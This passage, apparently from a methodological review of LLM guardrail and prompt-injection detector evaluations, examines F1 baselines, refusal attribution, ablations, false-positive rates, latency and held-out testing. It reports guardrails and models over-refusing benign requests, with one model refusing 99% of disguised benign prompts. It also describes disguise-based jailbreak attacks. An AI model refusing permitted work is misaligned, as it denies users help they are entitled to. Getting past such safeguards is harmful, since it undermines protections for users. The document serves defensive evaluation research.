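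A detector's score depends partly on its threshold. When Shire and Kim ran a ProtectAI detector at two thresholds, its F1 rose from 0.90 to 0.93, but the share of harmless security prompts it flagged also rose, from 22% to 32%. Unless researchers compare guardrails at the same false-positive rate, a new one can score higher than an old one simply by flagging more prompts.

### What a filter scores for flagging everything

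F1 needs its own baseline, which is the score of a filter that flags every prompt. If a share p of the test prompts are attacks, this filter's true positives are the share p, its false positives are the share 1 − p, and it has no false negatives. Its F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is therefore 2p / (2p + 1 − p), or 2p / (1 + p).

If a share p of prompts is harmful, a filter that flags a random share q of all prompts has an F1 score of about 2pq / (p + q). This grows with q, so a filter with no skill scores highest when it flags every prompt.

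*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's report on its own detector, includes this baseline. It is 0.844 on their collection of 12,111 prompts, which means about 73% of the prompts are attacks. Their detector scored about 0.986, so it clearly does better than the baseline.

The baseline varies enormously between test sets:

| Test set | Share of attacks | F1 for flagging everything | A reported F1 on the same set |
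|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, unseen datasets | 3.5% | 0.07 | 0.57 (random forest) |
| Zizzo and colleagues, main test | 16% | 0.28 | 0.29 (OpenAI's moderation filter) |
| Shire and Kim, main test | 53% | 0.69 | 0.57 (Llama Guard 3-1B) |
| Goehausen and Sousa | 73% | 0.84 | 0.99 (their own detector) |

An F1 of 0.57 is well above the baseline in the top row and well below it in the third. A filter may still be useful if its score is near or below the baseline. OpenAI's filter caught only 17% of the attacks, but 97% of its flags were correct, so it behaved very differently from a filter that flags every prompt. On the Goehausen and Sousa collection, a filter that caught 73% of attacks and never flagged a benign prompt would score the same 0.84 as one that flagged every prompt. When a score is near the baseline, the reviewer should ask for the detection rate and false-positive rate.

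The formula applies to F1 with attacks as the positive class. If a paper averages the F1 of the two classes, flagging every prompt scores half as much, because its F1 on benign prompts is zero. When 73% of the prompts are attacks, that score is 0.42.

### Counting who refused

Papers usually add the guardrail's blocks to the model's own refusals and credit the guardrail with the total. Zhang and colleagues show that evaluators can separate the blocks from the refusals with data they already have.

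Some guardrails check each request before the model sees it and return a fixed message if they block it. A blocked request never reaches the model, so it can't also be counted as a model refusal. The evaluator counts blocks by searching the stored replies for the exact message, then has a judge count refusals among the remaining replies. The guardrail's share of refusals is the number of blocks divided by the total number of blocks and model refusals.

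Zhang and colleagues applied this to WildGuard, an open guard model that reads only text. They placed it in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. They changed the text that reached the guardrail and kept the guardrail, models, request set and judge the same.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks by WildGuard, out of 100 | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
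|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause either of the first two situations. The third comes from a flaw in the evaluation harness, the code that runs the test. It can't occur in a running service, because if the guardrail received the plain request, there would be no disguise.

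For each disguised attack, a harness has to keep track of both the plain request from the benchmark and the disguised version that the attacker sends. The reference code that Zhang and colleagues examined builds every stage of a defence from a single prompt field, which can't hold both. Someone who copies that code faithfully can therefore give the defence the plain request while the model receives the disguised one. WildGuard appeared to cut attack success by 38 to 59 points when it was given the plain request, but by 9 to 20 points when it was given the text that an attacker would send.

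It is unclear how often this has distorted published results. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other harnesses and of a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the two texts side by side without labeling them, but they found no published number that the flaw had inflated. The only confirmed case is in their own tests. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask which text the guardrail read, but not to assume that a published result is inflated.

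The evidence for the split itself is stronger. Zhang and colleagues thought of it after collecting their first results, so they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of settings, where both held. The exact percentages come from one guardrail, two models and two kinds of disguise, and will differ elsewhere.

### A share of refusals is not an effect

The guardrail's share of refusals shows which component refused, but not what would have happened without the guardrail. In the invented paper, the guardrail made 60 of the 98 refusals, or 61%. But without it, the model still refused 84, so the guardrail added only 14.

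The two figures differ because the guardrail runs before the model, so it is credited with every prompt it blocks. If the model behaves the same way each time, it would have refused 46 of the 60 blocked prompts anyway.

Fourteen points is a reasonable result, since the number of prompts that got through fell from 16 to 2. Reporting that drop would have made a better argument for the middleware than "refuses 98%". The paper would still need to show that a written instruction couldn't have stopped the same 14 prompts.

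Zhang and colleagues' data include much wider gaps between share and effect. These rows are for harmful requests in plain text, with no disguise:

| Guardrail and model | Blocks, out of 100 | Guardrail's share | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | 100 | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| WildGuard, Pixtral | 100 | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5% | 5% |
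| Llama Guard 3, Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45% | 9% |

Llama Guard 3, placed in front of InternVL3, blocked 81 harmful requests but made no measurable difference, because InternVL3 already refused nearly all of them. In front of Pixtral, the same 81 blocks cut attack success by 36 percentage points. A paper that tested only InternVL3 could truthfully report that the guardrail blocks 81% of harmful requests and produces 84% of the system's refusals, but readers couldn't tell from those figures that the system was equally safe without it.

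### Taking middleware apart

When middleware has several parts, reviewers also need to know which parts improve safety. An ablation can remove one part, keep only one part, or replace a part with a trivial version. These designs measure different things, and the first two can lead to different conclusions about the same part.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results allow both kinds of removal. They tested seven safeguards: a guard model, two filters for odd-looking text, two small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, the safety prompt, and a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. In each configuration, an automated attacker searched for prompts that would get through.

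| Safeguards in place | Attack success | Benign requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8 |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26 |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82 |
| All seven | 2% | 83 |

Removing the guard model shows that the stack depends on it, and keeping only the guard model shows how little the other six add. Attacks succeed 3% of the time with the guard model alone and 2% with all seven, a difference too small to detect in 300 attempts, while the other six cause 57 more refusals per 100 benign requests. An abstract that reported only the 2% in the bottom row would make all seven look worthwhile. The other six may still help against other attackers, since a second type of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time.

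Removing one part at a time can also make useful parts seem to contribute nothing. If two filters catch the same 90 attacks out of 100, removing either one changes nothing, so a table of removals would suggest that neither matters. Yet removing both would let all 100 attacks through. The table should also include results for each filter working alone.

The best way to test an elaborate component is to replace it with a simpler one. Wu and Maslowski's courtroom detector, described earlier, performed worse than a single direct question to the same model. Removing the courtroom couldn't have shown this, because no detector would have been left. The replacement should also control for anything else introduced with the component. *ConsisGuard* examines whether its gains come from its training method or merely from the extra synthetic data that the method used. The same question applies to any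 guardrail that comes with its own dataset.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, show why an ablation needs more than one test set. They built a score from handwritten rules that look for attempts to override instructions or imitate a system message. When they added it to RoBERTa, a neural classifier, the average F1 over the two classes stayed at 0.954 on familiar data and rose from 0.748 to 0.750 on new data. They call the gains modest, and their rules added nothing to the combined detector's score of 0.954.

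They also added features to a word-count classifier one at a time. On familiar data, flags for suspicious phrases raised its score from 0.60 to 0.64, and adding the rule-based score raised it to 0.69. On a set of injections mixed with harmless prompts that resemble them, the word-count classifier alone scored 0.81, the best result of any detector they tried. Adding the flags cut this to 0.62, and the rule-based score recovered only a little of the loss. If they had tested only on familiar data, they would have reported that every feature helps.

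Ablations are also worth running because authors guess wrong about their own systems. Zhang and colleagues examined ECSO, a defence in which a model answers, judges whether its answer is harmful and, if so, answers again from a written description of the attached image. ECSO looked much better when the harness leaked the plain request to it, and they predicted that the leak was improving the harm judgement.

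To check, they leaked the request to one stage at a time. On InternVL3, attack success was 48% with no leak and 12% with a leak to every stage. Leaking only to the harm judgement gave 45%, which is within the noise, while leaking only to the stage that rewrites the answer gave 30%. Pixtral showed the same pattern. The leak hadn't made ECSO better at noticing attacks. It had replaced the attack with a plain request, which the model then refused. (This held for one of the two disguises they tried. With the other, no single stage made a clear difference.)

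### When layers miss the same attacks

As noted earlier, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks jointly miss 1% only if their misses are independent. In general, for two filters that see the same prompts, with miss rates a and b, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same prompts. With two miss rates of 10%, the square root is 0.09. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Of 10,000 attacks, 550 get past both filters instead of 100. The second filter is still worth something, since it nearly halves the misses, but it does far less than the multiplication promised.

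Authors can also multiply the wrong numbers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, attacks on the undefended model succeeded 74% of the time. When each of the six safeguards other than the guard model worked alone, the rate was between 65% and 75%, so most of them contributed nothing. Multiplying the six rates gives 14%, but this counts the model's own refusals six times. The measured rate for the six together was 57%.

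The main contribution of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study is to show why correlation between safeguards is harder to measure than it looks. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of the 100 harmful requests got through. Among the 15 pairs that didn't involve the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

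Repeated runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without safeguards. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards, and no pair had a correlation clearly different from the undefended figure. The results therefore don't show that the safeguards' shared failures come from how the safeguards work, though they don't show that the safeguards fail independently either. Correlations between safeguards, like other results, should be compared with an undefended baseline.

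Testing every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts produced an even more misleading number. The failures of two filters had a correlation of 1 because neither filter blocked a single prompt.

The safest course is to attack the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the six-layer result from the share of requests that got past every layer when each worked alone, which is more careful than multiplication. This method predicted that 47% of requests would get through, but 57% did. The best single layer let 65% through, so stacking helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. They also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

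The prediction was less accurate for benign requests. Of the 100 requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards running alone, so the predicted number of refusals was 60. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The safety prompt and the voting method both change what the model generates, so together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

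Most of these figures come from one small, weakly trained model. An LLM graded the attacks, and a second LLM graded those the first declined to judge. On a model that refuses more readily, the six layers let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The percentages won't apply to other systems, but the prediction was too optimistic on both models.

### Do deployers care only about the total?

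Someone who runs a chatbot might reply that if the whole system refuses 98% of harmful requests, it makes no difference to them whether the guardrail or the model refused them.

The total, along with benign refusals, is the right measure for deciding whether this exact system is safe enough to launch. Zhang and colleagues agree that their split doesn't measure how well a system works, and that a system whose guardrail does nothing may still be safe because of its model. Overlap can also be useful, because a guardrail that mostly repeats the model's refusals is a backup in case an update makes the model more compliant.

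But a backup is useful only if it works when the model fails, and the total number of refusals can't show whether it does. When requests were in images, InternVL3 with a text-only guardrail refused 91 out of 100, and with a guardrail that also reads images it refused all 100. The text-only guardrail had blocked none of these requests and the other had blocked 99, but a deployer who saw only the totals might reasonably choose whichever guardrail was cheaper. With Pixtral, which answers far more of these requests, attack success was about 60% with the text-only guardrail, the same as with no guardrail, and 2% with the one that reads images.

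Deployers replace their models often, and most readers of a guardrail paper will use the guardrail with a model that the paper didn't test. The reported total applies only to the tested combination of model and guardrail. To estimate the guardrail's effect on a different model, readers need the undefended rate and the number of blocks, preferably for one model that refuses a lot and one that doesn't.

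## False positives and delay: what the guardrail costs ordinary users

A guardrail checks every message sent to a chat assistant, though almost none of the users are attackers. The checks take time and computing power, and the guardrail sometimes refuses harmless requests by mistake. A paper that reports only how many attacks its guardrail stops leaves out these effects on ordinary users.

### The base-rate problem

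Security researchers met this problem before LLMs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that because computer break-ins are so rare, the false-positive rate limits intrusion-detection software more than the detection rate does.

He explains the point with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

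The same arithmetic applies to guardrails. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, and its guardrail detects 95% of the attacks. The number of false alarms then depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
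| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Better detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real. At a 1% false-positive rate, catching every attack would raise it from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate of attacks.

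Authors seldom know the base rate, but a reviewer can try several. If 1% of requests were attacks, a 1% false-positive rate would make 49% of alarms real. If 1 in 10,000 were attacks, fewer than 1% would be. The Jev filter described earlier had a precision of 96.7% on a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 requests, its precision would be about 1%. (Many of the benign prompts in that test sound dangerous, so the filter would probably flag less of ordinary traffic.)

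Axelsson was mainly worried about the people who answer alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false, though nobody had tested this in computer security.

When a guardrail blocks requests automatically, its false positives affect the users it refuses rather than an operator who might stop trusting its alarms. For those users, the false-positive rate matters more than the share of alarms that are real, and the chance of a wrong refusal grows with repeated use. At a 1% rate, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day has an 18% chance of at least one wrong refusal that day, and an agent that passes through 50 checks in one task has a 39% chance of at least one wrong block. At a 0.1% rate, these chances fall to 2% and 5%. These figures assume that errors occur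 at random. In practice, errors cluster on certain topics, so some users will never see one and others will see them often.

### Operating points and what AUC hides

A detector that returns a score has a definite false-positive rate only once someone sets a threshold. The threshold determines the operating point, which is the pair of detection rate and false-positive rate that users will experience. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can be reported without choosing one.

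AUC is the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, from 0% to 100%. It covers every detection threshold, and most of those thresholds are useless in practice. The part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate is only 0.01 wide, so it can add at most 0.01 to the total. A detector that caught nothing below a 1% false-positive rate and everything above it would have an AUC of 0.99.

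OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for developers, describes a guardrail that uses an LLM to check whether each tool call, and each result a tool returns, fits the user's request. OpenAI tested six models in this role on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained an action the user hadn't asked for. With gpt-4.1-nano, the AUC was 0.94, but the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 0.000.

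At a detection rate of 80%, the same model had a precision of 98.2%, which on this test set means seven or eight false alarms among 500 benign cases, or about 1.5%. So the detector catches most attacks at a 1.5% false-positive rate but none at 1%, probably because it gives its highest confidence score to hundreds of attacks and a handful of benign cases, and no threshold can separate cases with the same score. A developer who can tolerate a 1.5% false-positive rate might find this detector useful, while one who needs 1% can't use it, and the AUC doesn't distinguish these situations.

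The precision figure also depends on how common attacks are in the test set. At one attack per 1,000 requests, precision would fall from 98.2% to about 5%. OpenAI's example configuration sets the threshold at 0.7, but the results table doesn't give the error rates at that threshold.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, built a prompt-injection detector and a benchmark on which to compare it with earlier ones. They report detection rates at low false-positive rates alongside AUC:

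| Detector | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, main version (8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield built on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield built on FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptGuard, from Meta | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |

A detector with a higher AUC doesn't always catch more attacks at a given false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the DeBERTa version catches far fewer attacks than the FLAN-T5 version despite a slightly higher AUC, and PromptGuard catches fewer than InjecGuard despite a much higher one. At 0.1%, PromptGuard catches more than InjecGuard, so a ranking at one false positive rate may not hold at another.

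At its default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of benign inputs. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to get false positives down to 1%, and PromptGuard then caught 12.8% of attacks. Meta had reported a 71% detection rate at the same false-positive rate on its own data, so the detection rate at a given false-positive rate doesn't carry over from one dataset to another.

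The comparison favours PromptShield, which was trained on the benchmark's own training data. The evaluation data came from different sources but used some of the same attack templates with new wording. Jacob and colleagues also chose every detector's threshold on the evaluation data, and say they should have used separate data. Neither problem seems big enough to explain the difference between 65.3% and 9.4%.

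Choosing the threshold with the best F1 can also hide the operating point. Goehausen and Sousa report two thresholds for their detector, Gate. The one with the best F1 (0.987) caught 98.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. The other, limited to a 1% false-positive rate, had an F1 of 0.974 and caught 95.4% of attacks. On the 100,000 requests above, the best-F1 threshold would catch three or four more attacks but wrongly flag about 3,200 more harmless requests. Its F1 is still higher because about 73% of the test prompts are attacks, which leaves relatively few harmless prompts to flag wrongly.

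The ranking of detectors can also depend on whether they are compared by F1 or by the share of attacks they catch at a fixed false-positive rate. On one of the unfamiliar test sets that Akinrele and Gowda used, DeBERTa had the highest average F1, at 0.753, and caught 34% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. RoBERTa combined with Akinrele and Gowda's handwritten rules had an F1 of 0.750 and caught 46% at the same false-positive rate.

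### One threshold for every test set

A deployed guardrail can't adjust its threshold according to which benchmark a request resembles. If a paper's results use the best threshold for each dataset, no single deployment could produce them all. Goehausen and Sousa criticise this practice, and their alternative is worth copying even though they work for the company that makes the detector.

The evaluation of Gate pooled 16 public datasets and scored each prompt with a version of Gate that hadn't been trained on it. A single threshold for all the datasets was then chosen from those scores to give the highest F1 while keeping false positives at or below 1%.

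When a competitor has a published false-positive rate on a dataset, Gate's threshold is adjusted to match that rate before their scores are compared. On the ILION-Bench benchmark, Gate's F1 at its normal threshold was 10.5 points below the leading system's. At a matched false-positive rate of 7.9%, the gap was 1.6 points, so most of the original gap came from where the two thresholds were set.

Some of the protocol's weaknesses favor Gate. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose the matched thresholds on the same prompts they then scored, which inflates the results a little. According to the notes to their main table, apart from a separate column for the vendor Lakera, the table shows a matched comparison only where matching improves Gate's score, so readers don't see the cases where matching would have lowered it. They also didn't rerun the competing products and depend instead on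 published figures, of which the false-positive rate is the least often reported.

Repeating the best-F1 threshold choice on five portions of the data gave thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65, which the paper calls tight clustering. F1 stayed between 0.985 and 0.987 throughout, so the check mostly shows that F1 hardly responds to the threshold.

### Which benign prompts to test

A false-positive rate means little without a description of the benign prompts used to measure it. Lakera advertises a rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, which Goehausen and Sousa say comes from an internal benchmark with the product tuned for each customer. They also cite an outside measurement on the public set NotInject, equivalent to a rate of 12.4%. Both figures may be correct, because the prompts and the product's tuning differed.

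A guardrail paper should report the rate separately on these kinds of benign text:

- **Ordinary traffic.** A random sample of the service's own requests is best. Public substitutes include WildChat and LMSYS, which are collections of real conversations with chatbots.
- **Harmless prompts that look suspicious.** XSTest contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but aren't, and NotInject has 339 harmless prompts with words such as "ignore" that are common in injections.
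- **Benign text in the same format as the attacks.** If the attacks arrive in Base64, inside a role-play or in a retrieved document, some of the harmless text should too.

Only ordinary prompts can be used to estimate how often typical users will be refused. Harmless prompts that look suspicious test whether the guardrail reacts to vocabulary. Wang and colleagues measured both, and a different guardrail performed worst on each. On OR-Bench, the suspicious-looking set, it was SelfDefend, which asks an LLM to judge the request and wrongly flagged 22.1% of the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, it was GradientCuff, which examines the protected model's internal gradients and wrongly flagged 8.3%. A paper that tests only one kind of prompt could miss a high false-positive rate on the other.

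A detector held to a low false-positive rate can miss nearly all attacks when the benign prompts are hard to classify. Akinrele and Gowda tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, on a mix of injections and NotInject prompts. It caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at 5%. On Qualifire, a more conventional benchmark, it caught more attacks at both rates than the other detectors they compared. The two sets also contained different attacks, so the NotInject prompts may not account for the whole drop.

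Jacob and colleagues point out that people chatting with a model have little reason to inject instructions against themselves, so nearly all of a prompt-injection detector's alarms on chat are false. Their detector raised more false alarms on chat when they left chat out of the training data. But including it reduced detection on application data from 70.9% to 53.7% at their strictest threshold.

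### When a model refuses everything

The benign text that papers most often leave out is text in attack format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much this omission can conceal in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They replaced the letters in 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes with lookalikes from other alphabets, then put the requests in a template that told the model the text was encoded and asked it to work with the text. They gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the requests in both this form and plain text.

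| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Benign refused, plain | Harmful refused, disguised | Benign refused, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused 99% of the benign requests, so its refusals no longer distinguished harmful requests from benign ones. Qwen still refused harmful requests three times as often as benign ones. A benchmark containing only the disguised harmful requests would not show this difference. It would rate all four models as about equally safe, with Llama slightly ahead.

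Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. For disguised text, it was 0 points for Llama and 61 for Qwen. For a guardrail, the harm gap is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A filter that flags everything has a gap of zero, though its F1 can still be fairly high. The gap can't replace the two rates, because a guardrail with 95% detection and 5% false positives has the same gap as one with 90% and 0%, and the base-rate table shows how differently they would affect ordinary users.

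The team also tried the template around undisguised text. Llama's refusals of benign requests rose from 10% to 83%, so most of the effect on Llama came from telling it that the text was encoded. Qwen's refusals rose from 11% to 12%. If a paper compared only undisguised text with the full attack, its reviewers could attribute both models' refusals to the disguise.

Leaving benign text out of a test can also hide improvements. Tülu's developers released versions of the model from three stages of training. Between the first and last versions, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while refusals of disguised benign requests fell from 79% to 48%.

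These are small models, and the result depends on the disguise. With bold mathematical letters instead of lookalikes, Llama kept a gap of 18 points. The experiment also measured refusals by models rather than guardrails. But a guardrail that reacts to the format of an attack would produce the same pattern, and its developers wouldn't notice if they measured false positives only on plain text.

It is reasonable to refuse text in lookalike letters on the grounds that hardly any legitimate user writes that way, though Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. The argument is weaker for Base64, role-play or translated text, which all have ordinary uses. In either case, the paper should say that the guardrail blocks the format, instead of claiming that it recognises harm.

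### Figures from live traffic

The most informative false-positive figures come from developers who can test on their own users' requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe classifiers that Anthropic trained to screen requests and replies for help with chemical weapons. They ran the model with and without the classifiers on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from free and paying users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

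This is good reporting because it gives the sample's source and size, subtracts the refusals that the model would have made anyway, and includes the computing overhead alongside the refusals. Sharma and colleagues also set the thresholds on other data, WildChat and OR-Bench, with a stated limit on false positives for each.

A reader still has to check which version each number describes. The abstract also cites more than 3,000 hours of attempts by outsiders to break the system. Those attempts targeted an early prototype that refused about 44% of traffic, while the 0.38 points describe a later, much less strict version. The paper states this clearly, but someone who read only the abstract could easily credit one system with both results. Claims about protection and about the burden on ordinary users need to describe the same version at the same threshold.

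The successor system burdens users far less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment, in which the system classified live traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Nobody had labelled this traffic as benign, so some of the flags may be correct, and the number of false alarms is probably somewhat lower. Outsiders can't check either paper's production figures, since only Anthropic has the data.

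### Who gets the false alarms

An average over all traffic can hide a large increase in refusals for a few users. If a topic makes up 1% of traffic and accounts for all of a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, people asking about it face 38 extra refusals in every 100 conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that their increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as expected for a filter that targets chemical weapons, so students and chemists face more extra refusals than the average suggests.

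The false-positive rate also depends on how broad the policy is. When the same team applied its improved method to a broader set of rules, covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

Shire and Kim's classifiers, described earlier, also flagged harmless prompts about security far more often than ordinary ones. People who work in a field that a guardrail restricts will therefore tend to get the most wrong refusals, even though they may have the best reasons to ask.

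Much less evidence exists on how false-positive rates differ between groups of users. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector only on English text. Goehausen and Sousa say that their test data under-represents clinical notes, legal contracts and financial filings, and that less widely used languages are a known gap. A paper that proposes a guardrail for a hospital should therefore report the guardrail's false-positive rate on clinical text and for each language the hospital's patients use. A low average rate on general web prompts is weak evidence about those rates.

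### Delay and computing cost

Users notice delay as well as refusals. Kumar and colleagues count both as loss of usability, and note that guardrails built on LLMs typically take five to ten times as long as smaller classifiers. Wang and colleagues measured the extra delay by subtracting the response time without the guardrail from the response time with it, and measured the extra graphics-card memory in the same way.

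Most of the guardrails tested added no more than about half a second on benign prompts. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, was among the slowest and used the most memory. It also gave the best protection. 13.5% of attacks succeeded when it was used as an input filter, compared with 23.7% with no guardrail.

Delay also depends on where the detector runs. The same detector took longer as an output filter than as an input filter, because an output filter usually waits for the model to finish its reply. Sharma and colleagues avoid the wait by scoring the reply as the model writes it and stopping the model partway if the score gets too high.

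Authors need to measure delay on benign requests. In Wang's tests, some input filters made the system faster on attack prompts, because a blocked request never reaches the model. A paper that timed its guardrail on its attack set could report a speedup that ordinary users would not experience.

Average and median delays can also be misleading. Gate has a median delay of 53 milliseconds, but about one request in ten goes to a slower second step, and the slowest 5% of requests take 571 milliseconds or more. Delays add up for agents. OpenAI's injection guardrail takes a median of about 1.5 seconds with its default model and runs before and after each tool call. A task with ten tool calls would need 20 checks, which would take about 30 seconds if they run one after another.

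Wang and colleagues average five measures into one score: delay, memory use, false positives, attack success and the share of attacks that get past the guardrail. They stress that no guardrail is best on all five. Prompt Guard ranks first; it lets about 60% of attacks through, but it is small and fast and rarely flags benign prompts. GuardReasoner ranks last when used as an input filter.

That ranking depends on giving memory the same weight as attack success, but someone who pays for a hosted guardrail may not care about memory. If we average only the other four measures, Prompt Guard falls to fourth and WildGuard, run as an output filter, comes first. Readers therefore need the separate numbers, not just a composite score, so that they can weigh them for themselves.

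### When a high false-positive rate is acceptable

Whether a false-positive rate is too high depends on what happens after a classifier flags an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate version of their system in which a cheap classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Nearly all of that 10% is presumably harmless, but the cheap classifier never refuses anyone. It costs about a third as much to run as the accurate one, so using both costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of what running the accurate classifier on everything would. A reviewer should apply a strict false-positive limit to the final decision and judge the first classifier mainly by the attacks it misses.

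When people review the alarms, the workload depends on traffic. At 100,000 requests a day, a 10% flag rate means 10,000 daily reviews, and Axelsson's warning about operators who stop believing the alarms fully applies. One person could manage the 20 daily reviews that the same rate produces on a small internal tool with 200 requests a day. More false alarms are also acceptable when a guardrail asks the user to confirm an action than when it refuses outright, as long as users don't get into the habit of confirming without reading.

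How many wrong refusals are acceptable depends on how much harm the guardrail prevents. In the example of 100,000 requests, a 1% false-positive rate means 999 wrong refusals for 95 attacks caught, or about 10.5 for each attack. That may be reasonable if each attack would empty a bank account, and hard to justify if it would produce a rude joke.

However, the average is the wrong figure for choosing a threshold. Moving Gate from its 1% operating point to its best-F1 threshold would add about 3,200 wrong refusals and catch three or four more attacks, or roughly 900 wrong refusals for each extra attack caught. A developer could reasonably accept the average rate but reject that one.

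Even ten or eleven wrong refusals per attack prevented is too low an estimate if the model would have refused many of the attacks itself. The model in the invented paper refused 84% of harmful prompts with no guardrail. At that rate, only 16 of the attacks here would have succeeded without the guardrail. If it caught 95% of those, it would prevent about 15 attacks, with around 66 wrong refusals for each.

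## Attack sets: familiar prompts, unseen prompts and adaptive attackers

The 95% detection rate in the last example is the share of attacks in the test set that the guardrail caught. Real attacks may look quite different, and some will come from people who have studied the guardrail. How well a detection rate predicts performance against real attacks depends on where the test prompts came from.

| Kind of test | Source of the attacks | What a good result supports |
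|---|---|---|
| Same-source | New prompts from datasets that also supplied training data | The guardrail handles more text of the kinds it learned from |
| Held-out-source | Datasets that played no part in training or in choosing the threshold | It also handles some unfamiliar text |
| Adaptive | People or programs that know the guardrail and revise their attacks to get past it | It withstood those attackers, within the limits of the test |

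Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, says that researchers typically test malicious-prompt detectors only on familiar prompts, and that the scores are often close to perfect.

### Holding out whole datasets

Same-source tests usually use cross-validation. Researchers pool their datasets, shuffle the prompts and divide them into, say, five parts. They train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. No prompt is in both the training and test sets at once, but every part contains prompts from every dataset.

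Each dataset has its own style, which can reveal whether its examples are malicious or benign. Of the 17 datasets that Fomin tested separately, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A classifier that learns to recognise old office emails can label them all benign without learning anything about attacks.

A held-out-source test removes this shortcut:

1. Collect datasets from different sources. Fomin used 18, with about 105,000 prompts, and merged two that were nearly the same.
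2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train the classifier on the others, and fix the threshold without looking at the one set aside.
4. Test on the dataset set aside.
5. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, and report each result as well as the pooled one.

Fomin's main classifier uses the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as that model processes a prompt. Its AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. It therefore scored a benign prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across this and three other underlying models, AUC was lower by 0.080 to 0.165 when datasets were held out.

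Results for single datasets are easier to interpret. Six of them came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar source with accuracy when the classifier had never seen the source:

| Dataset | Prompts in the official test set | Accuracy, source familiar | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
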